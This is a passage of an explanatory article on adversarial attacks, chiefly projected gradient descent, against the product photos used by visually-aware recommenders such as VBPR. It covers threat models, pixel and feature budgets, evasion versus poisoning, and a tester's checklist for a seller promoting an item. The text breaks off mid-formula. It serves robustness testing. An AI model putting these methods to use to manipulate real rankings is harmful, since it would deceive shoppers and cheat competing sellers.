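# Projected Gradient Descent and Other Iterative Gradient Attacks on the Images Used by Recommender Systems

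## How recommenders use item images

A recommender system picks a short ranked list of items from a large catalogue for each user of a shop or media site. Most recommenders learn from records of what people bought, watched or clicked. Some, called visually-aware recommenders, also use the item's picture, which determines part of the score they compute for each pair of user and item. Most of the research uses clothing, where looks matter to buyers.

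Whoever supplies an item's picture has some influence over the ranking. Small, calculated changes to a photo's pixels can cause a neural network to produce the wrong output, and the same kind of calculation can be used to change a recommender's score. One standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the photo in many small steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. How well it works depends on where the picture enters the score's calculation and what else is used to compute it.

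### Learning a ranking from purchases

Shops automatically log purchases, clicks and page views, which researchers call implicit feedback. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) notes that these logs contain only positive observations. A user who never bought a certain lamp may dislike it, or may buy it next month. Earlier methods labelled every recorded pair of user and item 1 and every other pair 0, then fitted a model to the labels. But the model later has to rank the unrecorded pairs, and a model flexible enough to fit the labels perfectly would score all of them 0, so it could not rank them.

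Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) trains on comparisons instead. Each training example is a triple $(u, i, j)$ of a user $u$, an item $i$ that she chose, and an item $j$ that she has no logged interaction with. BPR assumes that she prefers $i$ to $j$.

The model underneath is often matrix factorization. It gives every user and every item a vector, typically some tens of numbers, and the score $\hat{x}_{u,i}$ is the inner product of the two. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers; training sets them. BPR takes the probability that $u$ prefers $i$ to $j$ to be $\sigma(\hat{x}_{u,i} - \hat{x}_{u,j})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and looks for the parameters that maximize

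$$\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{u,i} - \hat{x}_{u,j}) - \lambda \lVert\Theta\rVert^2 .$$

$\Theta$ is the set of all model parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large parameter values. Each training step draws a random triple and adjusts the parameters to raise the score of $i$ relative to that of $j$. If $i$ already scores far above $j$, the parameters barely change.

This objective is a smooth substitute for AUC, the share of such pairs that the model orders correctly (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It depends only on the differences between a user's scores. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves her list unchanged, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

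A recommender that learns an item's vector only from interactions has nothing to learn from when an item is cold, meaning it has no recorded interactions. *VBPR* (He and McAuley, 2015) uses a looser definition of cold, fewer than five interactions in the training data. Such items made up around 60% of its Amazon test data and 80% of its data from Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site where a typical item sells once. On these items, BPR with matrix factorization reached an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.55. An item's photo is available to the recommender from the day the item goes on sale.

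### From a photo to a place in the list

Suppose a seller uploads a photo of a pair of sandals. The platform scales it to the input size of its feature extractor, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The feature extractor, a neural network usually pre-trained on another task, turns these numbers into a much shorter vector.

A common choice is ResNet-50, one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to sort photos into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. Its last convolutional stage produces a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The network averages each number over the 49 positions to get a single vector, and a final layer converts that vector into class scores. A recommender drops the final layer and keeps the vector. *An Empirical Study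 of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) uses ResNet-50 this way in its attack experiments.

ImageNet training teaches a network to tell a sandal from a running shoe, which is not the same as knowing who will buy the sandal. In the usual arrangement, as Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, describe it, the extractor stays fixed and the recommender learns a matrix that multiplies the feature vector and picks out what matters for preference. Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking (VBPR), the model of He and McAuley, is the standard example. Its score is

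$$\hat{x}_{u,i} = \underbrace{\gamma_u^{T}\gamma_i + \beta_i + \beta_u + \alpha}_{\text{without the photo}} + \underbrace{\theta_u^{T}\mathbf{E}f_i + \beta'^{T}f_i}_{\text{from the photo}} .$$

- $\alpha$ is a constant, the same for every user and item.
- $\beta_u$ and $\beta_i$ are single numbers for the user and the item. In practice $\beta_i$ picks up popularity.
- $\gamma_u$ and $\gamma_i$ are the user and item vectors of ordinary matrix factorization, with no visual content.
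- $f_i$ is the feature vector of the item's photo, with $F$ numbers.
- $\mathbf{E}$ is the learned projection, a matrix with $D$ rows and $F$ columns that shrinks $f_i$ to $D$ numbers.
- $\theta_u$ is the user's visual taste, a vector of $D$ numbers.
- $\beta'$ is a vector of $F$ numbers, and $\beta'^{T}f_i$ measures how much users in general like the look of the item.

With ResNet-50, $F$ is 2,048. He and McAuley used an older AlexNet-type network, for which $F$ is 4,096, and suggested a $D$ of about 20. BPR training sets everything except $f_i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_u$ cancel out because they are the same for both items in a comparison. Papers differ in whether they keep the last term. *Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) omits it, so two published attacks on "VBPR" may use different formulas.

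Only the last two terms depend on the photo. Their sum is $(\mathbf{E}^{T}\theta_u + \beta')^{T} f_i$, so for a trained model the score is a straight-line function of the feature vector, with a fixed slope for each user. All the nonlinearity is in the extractor, which turns the pixels into $f_i$. The recommender computes this score for the sandals and every other item the user has not yet interacted with, sorts the items by score and shows the top $K$.

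In He and McAuley's tests, VBPR's visual terms raised AUC by over 12% on average compared with plain BPR, and by more than 28% on cold items. The gain was smallest for phones and phone accessories, where a purely image-based method did better than VBPR on cold items.

*Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* (2025) describes ResNet-50 as still widely adopted in multimodal recommendation, which combines images with text or other content. Other image extractors are also in use. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, warn that results from a pipeline using ResNet-50 and one using VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, may differ because of the extractor rather than the recommender. *Teach Multimodal Recommendation Model to See via Personalized Visual Extraction* (2026) takes its features from CLIP, a network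 trained on pictures paired with text.

Some images in the popular Amazon datasets are corrupted or missing, and *A Survey on Multimodal Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that recent work has shifted towards ready-made feature vectors. These vectors are enough for comparing recommenders, but testing robustness to pixel attacks requires the original photos, plus the extractor and preprocessing that produced the vectors.

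### Two other ways to use the picture

The simplest visual recommender learns nothing from purchases at all. It ranks items by how closely their photos resemble those of the things a user already has. Liu and Larson call their version AlexRank, after the extractor AlexNet, and score an item by

$$p_{u,i} = -\frac{1}{|I_u^{+}|}\sum_{j \in I_u^{+}} \lVert f_i - f_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $I_u^{+}$ is the set of items the user has interacted with. The minus sign makes a small distance a high score. There is no popularity term and no item vector, so the photo decides everything.

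*Visually-Aware Fashion Recommendation and Design with Generative Image Models* (Kang, Fang and colleagues, 2017) introduces DVBPR, which instead trains the extractor together with the recommender. Its score is $\theta_u^{T}\Phi(X_i)$, where $X_i$ is the photo and $\Phi$ is an eight-layer network whose output has the same length as the user vector (50 in the experiments). In each training step, the network processes photos of one item the user chose and one she did not, and the BPR objective adjusts the network's weights along with the user's vector. Kang and colleagues left out the item bias and the non-visual item vector because the model did better without them, so the photo is the model's only information about an item, as in AlexRank. But the extractor can't be downloaded from a public library, which affects what an outside attacker can compute.

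Kang and colleagues compared the three designs with plain BPR on the same data. Their nearest-neighbour method, VisRank, works like AlexRank. "Cold" again means fewer than five observations in training.

| AUC | BPR, no images | VisRank | VBPR | DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men, all items | 0.645 | 0.659 | 0.709 | 0.741 |
| Amazon Men, cold items | 0.513 | 0.655 | 0.686 | 0.692 |
| Tradesy, all items | 0.586 | 0.646 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
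| Tradesy, cold items | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.753 | 0.779 |

Even VisRank easily beats BPR on cold items. The datasets are very sparse, with two or three observations per item on average, which is when images help most.

Images appear to help less when the data is denser and includes text descriptions. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?*, replaced the image vectors in 14 multimodal recommenders with constants or random noise, during both training and use. Most of the models lost little accuracy. Replacing the text vectors reduced accuracy far more, though VBPR stayed about as accurate even without either kind of content. *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* used a similar approach but found that recommenders did better with meaningful item features than with noise. Ye and colleagues had filtered their data so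 that every item had at least five interactions, which removes the cold items for which images help most.

Cohen and colleagues found their attack effective even where visual features contributed only modestly to the recommender's performance, so a small accuracy gain does not imply a small risk. This fits the formula, because accuracy tests measure what ordinary photos add, while an attacker can search for a photo whose feature vector lies far along the direction that a user's weights score highly.

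### Where a new item enters

Scoring a whole catalogue with a complex model takes a lot of computation, so large platforms often rank items in two stages. A simpler model selects candidates for each user, and a more complex one puts them in order. In Liu and Larson's experiments, BPR selects 1,000 candidates per user and a visually-aware model ranks them, so a photo can help an item only if the item is among the candidates. A cold item has no interactions for BPR to learn from, so Liu and Larson add it to the candidates themselves, as a platform would if it wanted new items to start collecting interactions.

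Sellers usually supply the photo. Catalogues can contain millions of items, and Cohen and colleagues point out that few platforms could photograph them all, so Amazon lets sellers upload product photos and YouTube lets creators upload thumbnails. A platform could forbid changes once an item has begun to collect interactions, as Liu and Larson suggest. The seller would still control the first upload, when the item has no interactions and its ranking depends most on the photo.

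### Adversarial examples, and why a ranking is a different target

*A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input $x^{adv} = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small, calculated change that causes a model to produce an erroneous output. In the survey's illustration, a network mistakes a slightly altered photo of a panda for a gibbon. Attacks on images usually cap $\delta$ with a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. With a budget of 8, for example, no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

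An error is easy to define for a classifier because each photo has a correct label. The attack succeeds when the network gives a wrong label, or the particular wrong label the attacker wanted. A recommender has no correct label for a photo. It uses the same photo to compute a separate score for each user, so a change that raises the item's score for users who like plain leather may lower it for those who like bright canvas.

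Success also depends on the competition. Let $t_u$ be the $K$-th highest score among the rival items for user $u$. The attacked item gets into her top $K$ when its own score exceeds $t_u$, ties aside. The usual measure of success, the hit ratio, counts how often this happens:

$$\mathrm{HR@}K = \frac{\text{number of users with } \hat{x}_{u,i} > t_u}{\text{number of users}} .$$

Studies normally average the hit ratio over many attacked items. Accuracy tests also use a hit ratio, but they calculate it for items that users actually chose. Even small increases can be worth money. Liu and Larson note that on the Amazon Men data, a rise of 0.01 in HR@5 puts an item into the top five of about 340 more users.

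Suppose a shop has two users and recommends five items to each. The threshold for entering a list is the score of the fifth-best rival, which is 4.0 for Anna and 2.5 for Ben. A new photo raises an item's score from 2.0 to 3.0 for both users, so the item enters Ben's list but not Anna's, and HR@5 rises from 0 to 0.5. Raising Anna's score further, to 3.9, would not change HR@5. An attack can therefore raise the average score a lot without changing the hit ratio. Liu and Larson also caution that a fall in the average score does not necessarily mean the attack failed.

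In models such as VBPR, changing an item's photo changes only that item's score. This helps the attacker, because the thresholds stay fixed while they work on the photo. The advantage lasts only until someone retrains the model, which can change every score.

An attack's effect on the ranking has to be measured directly, because Anelli and colleagues found that the success rate at changing the extractor's predicted class did not track the effect on the recommendation lists. The correct rank for a new, or cold, item is unknown, so the sensible baseline is the same item's rank with its original photo. Liu and Larson rank each cold item twice among the same candidates, once with the original image and once with the altered one, and report the difference.

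## What the attacker knows and can change

A seller who can only upload photos and an engineer who can read the whole recommender could both use PGD, but a tester can learn little about one attack from the results of the other. The tester therefore has to write down a threat model, a description of the assumed attacker, before running an attack. Merra's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021), defines a threat model by the attacker's goal, capabilities, knowledge and timing. Liu and Larson add scale, the number of items under attack at once. They attack one item at a time because a small attack is the hardest to notice. Anelli and colleagues alter the photos of a whole product category, though few sellers control an entire category.

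### Knowledge, item by item

To run PGD on a photo, the attacker needs to know how the score changes with each pixel. Cohen and colleagues split this gradient into two factors. For user $u$ and the photo $X_i$ of item $i$,

$$\nabla_{X_i}\,\hat{x}_{u,i} = J_i^{T}\,\nabla_{f_i}\,\hat{x}_{u,i} ,$$

where the matrix $J_i$ holds the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel, and $\nabla_{f_i}\,\hat{x}_{u,i}$ the rate at which the score changes with each feature. The extractor's weights are enough to compute $J_i$. The other factor depends on the recommender's parameters and the user's vector. An attacker who lacks these can estimate it by uploading slightly different photos and watching the scores or rankings, so the number of uploads matters too.

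Published attacks assume different combinations of this knowledge. *AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows neither the extractor nor the recommender. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) assumes one who can read the whole recommender and who changes its stored image and text vectors instead of the photos. In the table, "derived" means the attacker can compute the quantity from the parameters, and "no" means the attack does not use it.

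| Attack, with the label its paper uses | Extractor weights | Recommender parameters | User vectors | Visible scores | Full rankings | Partial rankings | Image uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, "white-box" | yes | yes | yes | derived | derived | derived | 1 |
| Cohen and colleagues, "black-box" on scores | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | 640 |
| Cohen and colleagues, "black-box" on rankings | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | 640 |
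| Cohen and colleagues, "black-box", partial rankings | yes | no | no | no | no | top 1% | 640 |
| Anelli and colleagues, "white-box" | yes | no | no | no | no | all users' lists | 1 per item |
| Liu and Larson, insider, "high knowledge" | yes | visual part | yes | visual part | no | no | 1 |
| Liu and Larson, expert, "medium knowledge" | yes | no | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| Liu and Larson, semantic, "low knowledge" | no | no | no | no | no | no | 1 |
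| Ling and colleagues, "strict black-box" | no | no | no | no | no | no | 1 per item |
| Xian and colleagues, "white-box" | not used | yes | yes | derived | derived | derived | none |

The 640 uploads are 32 trial photos for each of 20 steps. Cohen and colleagues reached a hit ratio of roughly 0.5 with fewer uploads, using either 512 or 240, but the 240-upload attack took 15 steps instead of 8, and each step adds visible noise.

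Studies use different labels for the same attacker knowledge. Anelli and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the extractor and none of the recommender's parameters, and call this white-box. Cohen and colleagues make the same assumption about both components in three of their four attacks, but call it black-box. Merra, who also worked on the Anelli study, later labeled the same kind of attack "BB", for black-box. Merra's thesis also uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge of the model or the data. That term would fit several rows of the table, but readers still couldn't tell from it which part the attacker knows.

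A paper's list of assumptions can be incomplete, so it is safer to determine the attack's requirements from its formula. Liu and Larson describe their insider as having access to the user vectors, but the VBPR formula that this insider maximizes also contains the extractor and the learned projection $\mathbf{E}$, so the attack needs those too.

Some important knowledge and access fall outside the seven columns:

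- Liu and Larson's expert and semantic attackers must be able to name a popular product, whose photo they use as a model. Sales trends or advertising are enough for that.
- Ling and colleagues let their attacker read the interaction histories of 10% of users, about 3,400 people in the Amazon Men data. An ordinary seller has no such access.
- Cohen and colleagues' black-box attacker creates user accounts. To target a particular person, the attacker copies that person's history into a new account and watches how the item ranks there. With partial rankings, the attack needs two more accounts. If the histories consist of purchases, creating them costs money.

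Ling and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on private histories from the target site by preparing it on data from a different site. HR@5 against VBPR fell only from 0.0205 to 0.0188 on Amazon Men and didn't fall at all on Tradesy. The private histories therefore contributed little in these tests.

Knowledge of the recommender made a much larger difference in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. They attacked VBPR on clothing data, and each attack targeted one item and one user. HR@20 rose from close to zero to 0.91 with full knowledge, 0.58 with visible scores, 0.53 with full rankings and 0.23 with only the top 1% of the ranking.

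They treat the white-box result as an upper bound, which is useful but not guaranteed to hold. On their electronics data, the partial-ranking attack put the item first for 47% of the 100 user-item pairs and the white-box attack for 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, a gradient method finds a good photo but not necessarily the best one, so a failed white-box attack doesn't prove that a recommender is safe.

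### Pixels, stored features and learned embeddings

There are three places to apply a perturbation in a model such as VBPR, and each requires different access.

- Pixels: the attacker uploads an altered photo, $X_i + \delta$, which any seller can do.
- Stored image features: the attacker leaves the photo alone and replaces its feature vector $f_i$ with $f_i + \Delta$. This takes write access to the platform's data.
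- Learned embeddings: the attacker changes numbers that training produced, such as the item vector $\gamma_i$ or the user vector $\theta_u$. This takes write access to the model.

Xian and colleagues perturb stored features because this gives them finer control and takes less computation. They downloaded ready-made image and text vectors for Amazon products and allowed changes of up to 10% of each vector's length. On the sports data, a ten-step PGD attack on VBPR raised the average share of users with an unpopular item in their top 50 from 0.025% to 7.3%. Because the experiment used no images, it shows how sensitive the recommender is to its inputs, but not whether a seller could produce the altered vectors.

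In *MSAP*, Anelli, Bellogin and colleagues perturb learned embeddings and find that many small steps do more damage than one large step of the same total size. Merra explains why researchers attack a model's parameters in this way. A recommender without images or text takes only a user number and an item number as input. Even a slight change to the item number selects a different item, so an attacker can't make a small change to the input. Merra calls attacks on parameters "ideal", meaning that they test stability in the worst case.

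The word "embedding" can cause confusion. Xian and colleagues use it for stored features, while Liu and Larson call their method an embedding attack although it changes only pixels. Readers can reliably tell what an attack changes by checking which variable in the formula receives the perturbation.

Results for attacks at one point in the system don't necessarily hold at another, because the budgets allow different changes. If a feature vector has length 30 and the budget is 10%, the attacker may move the vector a distance of 3 in any direction, and will choose the direction in which the score rises fastest. But there may be no photo that produces the resulting vector. ResNet-50, for example, sets negative values to zero just before its final averaging, so its feature vectors never contain a negative number, but a perturbed vector can. An attacker who edits the photo also can't change the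 numbers in the vector independently. Cohen and colleagues considered searching for photos that would change one feature at a time, and judged the search intractable because every pixel affects all the features. Even if a suitable photo exists, it may look nothing like the product or differ from the original by more than the pixel budget allows.

A small pixel change can also move the feature vector much further than a feature budget allows. Anelli and colleagues ran PGD with a pixel budget of 8 on Amazon Men photos and measured a mean squared change of about 0.135 per feature, which is a distance of about 17 over 2,048 features. With a ResNet-50 trained to resist such attacks, the same pixel budget moved the vector by less than 1. There is no fixed conversion between the two budgets because the effect of a pixel change on the features depends on the extractor and the photo.

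Success in attacking stored features, or in defending against such attacks, is therefore weak evidence about what sellers can do. Liu and Larson found that adversarial training on feature vectors did not stop their pixel attacks. Researchers can relate the two kinds of attack by running the pixel attack, extracting the new feature vectors and checking how many fall within the feature budget.

### Was the recommender retrained?

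In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model, while in a poisoning attack, the attacker changes data on which a model will train. The same altered photo can serve both purposes. For example, if a platform retrains its model every night, a photo altered to evade the current model may also become training data for the next one.

Merra points out that evasion also requires the recommender to extract features when it computes a score. If the platform stores feature vectors and refreshes them only at retraining, a new photo has no effect until then.

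An attack is poisoning if the recommender trains on the altered images, and evasion otherwise. Liu and Larson studied evasion, leaving 1,000 cold items out of training and adding them afterwards. Cohen and colleagues also studied evasion, changing the photo after training. Anelli and colleagues studied poisoning. They first trained each recommender on clean photos to see which categories it favoured, then altered the photos of a less favoured category and trained a new model on them.

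Papers do not reliably label attacks as poisoning or test-time. *TAaMR* (Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra, 2020) alters photos of products in a rarely recommended category, such as socks, so that the extractor classifies them as products in a popular category, such as running shoes. Merra's thesis lists this attack under poisoning in one place and under test-time attacks in another. Ling and colleagues describe their aim as "recommendation poisoning" but report no retraining on the altered photos.

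The effects of evasion and poisoning have to be measured differently. With evasion, the model is the same before and after, so any change in the item's rank comes from the photo. With poisoning, the tester compares two separately trained models, which would differ somewhat even if every photo were the same, because training starts from random values and draws random examples. In one of Anelli and colleagues' tests, with VBPR on Amazon Men, the attacked category received about 11% fewer places in users' top 20 after a weak FGSM attack than before it. The attack may have backfired, or the drop may have come from random differences between the two training runs. Retraining several times on the clean photos would show how much variation to expect.

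Xian and colleagues treat every item as a possible target, because an evasion attacker can choose the item after training has ended and the defender can't know it in advance.

### Goals and audiences

An attacker may want to promote an item, demote one, or make the recommendations worse for everybody. Researchers often call the first two push and nuke attacks. Both damage the system's integrity, in Merra's terms, because they change the recommender's normal output. Making the recommendations worse for everybody damages availability, meaning that the system stops being useful.

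For a single item and user, promotion and demotion use the same gradient with opposite signs. They need different access, since a seller can upload a photo of her own sandals but normally can't replace a competitor's. She can still hurt competitors by promoting her own item, because every list has a fixed number of places. Liu and Larson therefore check how often ordinary items reach the top five while an attack promotes another item. Their insider attack reduced this availability more than the two attacks that needed less knowledge.

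The attacker may target one user, a segment or everyone. Cohen and colleagues define a segment as the users whose histories include a given item, such as a certain shoe. To target a segment, they create one artificial user whose history contains only that item. To reach everyone, they create 200 artificial users with one random item each. This needs no information about real users, but it may show the product to many uninterested people.

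What the hit ratio measures also depends on whom the attacker targets. With partial rankings on clothing data, Cohen and colleagues reached an HR@20 of 0.23 when they tailored each photo to one user, but the attack worked on about 1.6% of users when they aimed at everyone. Both figures are hit ratios, but the higher one measures only how often a tailored photo reached its intended user.

### A checklist for one seller

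For example, a seller might be about to list one new pair of sandals on a marketplace that has 100,000 items, ranks them with VBPR, and has announced that it uses the standard ResNet-50. To find out what the seller could achieve, a tester would first answer these questions.

- What does she want, and from whom? She wants to promote the sandals to everyone, so the tester reports the change in HR@K over all users.
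- Does she know the extractor? Yes, she can download the weights. The tester should confirm that the marketplace hasn't altered them.
- Does she know the recommender's parameters or any user vectors? No.
- Which outputs can she see? She sees the 50 items recommended to her own account, without scores. That is 0.05% of the catalogue, far less than the top 1% in Cohen and colleagues' weakest setting.
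- How many photos can she upload? The marketplace allows five, and none after the first sale. An attack that needs 240 uploads is out of reach.
- Can she create accounts or read other users' histories? She has one account and sees only her own purchases.
- What can she change? Only the pixels of her own photo. The tester sets the budget at 8 of 255 and attacks the image file, not the stored vector.
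- When does her photo take effect? The marketplace extracts features at upload and retrains every Sunday. The tester measures evasion on the current model, then retrains with the original photo and with the altered one, several times each.

The closest match in the table is Liu and Larson's expert attack, which requires the extractor, a popular product to imitate and one upload. The tester can also run the insider attack to see how much worse the damage could be if the user vectors leaked, but should report that result separately.

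## Running projected gradient descent through a recommender

An attacker with an offline copy of the whole recommender can compute how much changing each pixel of a photo would raise or lower a user's score. The attacker must then change 150,528 colour values at once without exceeding the limit on the perturbation. Researchers developed the usual methods for this on image classifiers between 2014 and 2017. To use them on a recommender, the attacker replaces the classifier's loss with a recommendation score and computes the gradient through more steps.

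### One step along the gradient

An attack on a classifier tries to raise its loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Let $X$ be the original photo and $g = \nabla L(X)$ the gradient, with one entry for each colour value. For a small enough change $\delta$,

$$L(X+\delta) \approx L(X) + g^{T}\delta .$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated this straight-line approximation as if it held across the whole budget and looked for the $\delta$ that raises it most. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move every value by the full $\epsilon$, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

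$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g) .$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Under the approximation, the gain is $\epsilon \sum_k |g_k|$. If there are $n$ values and the average size of a gradient entry is $m$, the gain is $\epsilon m n$. It grows with the number of pixels while the change to each one stays at $\epsilon$, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect.

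Goodfellow and colleagues show that FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly for logistic regression, which applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of the inputs. A deep network behaves like a weighted sum only close to the starting photo, and a full-budget step can land well outside that region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more nonlinearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one, so the weighted-sum approximation is worse than usual in the direction FGSM moves the photo.

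### Many small steps

An attack can take several short steps, recomputing the gradient at the new photo after each one, instead of the single step FGSM takes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) called this the basic iterative method (BIM). Each step changed every colour value by one brightness level, then clipped any value outside the budget. The attack took $\min(\epsilon+4,\ 1.25\epsilon)$ steps, which is 10 for a budget of 8. On 50,000 ImageNet photos, FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets did little further damage until they passed 32. BIM did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48.

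Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method in its general form, projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$X^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(X^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(X^{t}))\big) .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of photos that the budget allows, and the projection $\Pi_S$ replaces a photo outside $S$ with the nearest one inside it. The attack raises the loss, which is the same as doing gradient descent on the negative of the loss, so the word "descent" in its name still applies.

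Under a maximum-change budget, BIM and PGD use the same update. Papers that distinguish them usually start BIM from the original photo and PGD from a random point within the budget.

The gain from extra steps depends on the network and the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier to resist PGD, then attacked it on small colour photos with a budget of 8. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. They also note that at small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to produce nearly the same altered photos as PGD.

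The white-box attack of Cohen and colleagues takes the same signed steps but has no projection. They stop after 20 steps instead, so no colour value can move by more than 20 times the step size. Their formula uses $\epsilon$ for the step size, which is easy to mistake for a total budget. They chose the cap by measuring SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The average SSIM was 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. Beyond 20 steps, some noise became noticeable, mostly in plain white backgrounds.

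### Projecting back into the budget

For a maximum-change budget, projection means clipping each colour value separately. If $X$ is the original photo and $X'$ the photo after a step, the clipped value is

$$\min\{255,\; X+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\epsilon,\; X'\}\} .$$

This formula from Kurakin and colleagues enforces the budget and the valid brightness range together.

A Euclidean budget limits the length of the whole change, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2}$, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others change little. If $\delta$ is too long, the projection shrinks all of it by the same factor:

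$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right) .$$

A two-pixel change of $(0.12, -0.05)$ exceeds a budget of 0.10 under both the maximum-change and Euclidean measures. The maximum-change projection gives $(0.10, -0.05)$. The Euclidean length is 0.13, so the Euclidean projection multiplies both numbers by $0.10/0.13$ and gives about $(0.092, -0.038)$. The attacker must then clip the pixel values to the valid brightness range. Because the original photo is within that range, clipping can only bring the values closer to the original, so the result stays within the Euclidean budget.

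Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the step should match the perturbation budget. The steepest direction is the sign of the gradient under a maximum-change limit, and the gradient divided by its length, $g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, under a Euclidean limit. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, list the one-step Euclidean version as the Fast Gradient $L_2$ method.

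A budget for the change to each pixel value cannot be compared directly with a budget for Euclidean distance. Changing all 150,528 values of a photo by 8 levels moves it a Euclidean distance of about 3,100 levels.

Two maximum-change budgets can be in different units because networks rescale their inputs differently. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three conventions used for ImageNet classifiers. A change of 8 brightness levels becomes about 0.031 if the software divides by 255, about 0.063 if it stretches the range to run from −1 to 1, and stays at 8 if it only subtracts an average. A tester who sets $\epsilon$ after this rescaling has to convert both $\epsilon$ and the limits of the valid range.

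### Starting points, step sizes and step counts

Different starting points can lead PGD to different photos. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar. They concluded that a better photo, if one existed, would be hard to find by any method that uses only gradients.

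Even so, one run is not enough. The table shows their own results against a classifier of handwritten digits that was also trained to resist PGD. An attack with several starts succeeds on an image if any of its runs succeeds.

| Steps | Random starts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The 40-step runs used a budget of 0.3, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, and steps of 0.01. The runs on colour photos used a budget of 8 and steps of 2. In both cases, the number of steps times the step size exceeds the budget. If this product were smaller than the budget, a run starting at the original photo couldn't reach the edge of the allowed range. With a random start, a pixel's best value may be up to twice the budget away.

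Any fixed step size is a compromise between searching widely early on and refining the photo later. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step tended to level off below the best achievable loss, whatever the step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best value hasn't improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best photo so far. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 classifiers. Most of the exceptions were defences that disturb the gradient, where an extreme fixed step worked best.

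### Rounding to whole brightness levels

The optimizer works with fractional pixel values. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DMS* that JPEG, PNG and BMP files store only whole numbers, so saving the photo changes almost every pixel that the attack has just adjusted.

Converting pixel values to whole levels weakens some attacks far more than others. Bu and colleagues compared the success rates of 20 attack tools before and after this conversion, and 14 of them fell. An attack that combines PGD with gradients estimated from the classifier's outputs dropped from 100% to 53%, while the basic iterative method, which changes pixels in whole-level steps, stayed at 100%. They then ran Foolbox's version of the basic iterative method, which by default also searched between the original and the altered photo for the point where the label flips. That search produced fractional changes barely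 large enough to flip the label, and rounding undid 90% of the successes.

A tester can avoid most of this by using whole numbers of levels for the budget, the step size and the random starts. For example, a budget of 0.3 is 76.5 levels, and Bu and colleagues removed FGSM's small rounding loss by lowering the budget to 76. A whole-number budget also prevents rounding from pushing a pixel over the limit.

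If any pixel values are still fractional, they can be rounded in two ways. Zhu and colleagues round each value in the direction of its gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, round to the nearest level and, if that weakens the attack, search for improvements one pixel at a time. They count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. The equivalent test for a recommender is to save the photo, reload it, extract its features again and recompute the item's rank.

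### From a classifier's loss to a recommendation score

To promote an item to one user, the attacker replaces the loss $L$ with the item's score for that user, as Cohen and colleagues do. (Other attacks aim at an image category or combine many users' scores.) Write $s(X)$ for the score when the item has photo $X$, and $\phi(X)$ for the feature vector that the extractor computes. In the VBPR model of He and McAuley,

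$$s(X) = c_{u,i} + w_u^{T}\phi(X), \qquad w_u = \mathbf{E}^{T}\theta_u + \beta' ,$$

where $c_{u,i}$ collects the terms that don't involve the photo. The gradient's recommender factor is then simply $w_u$, and the chain rule becomes

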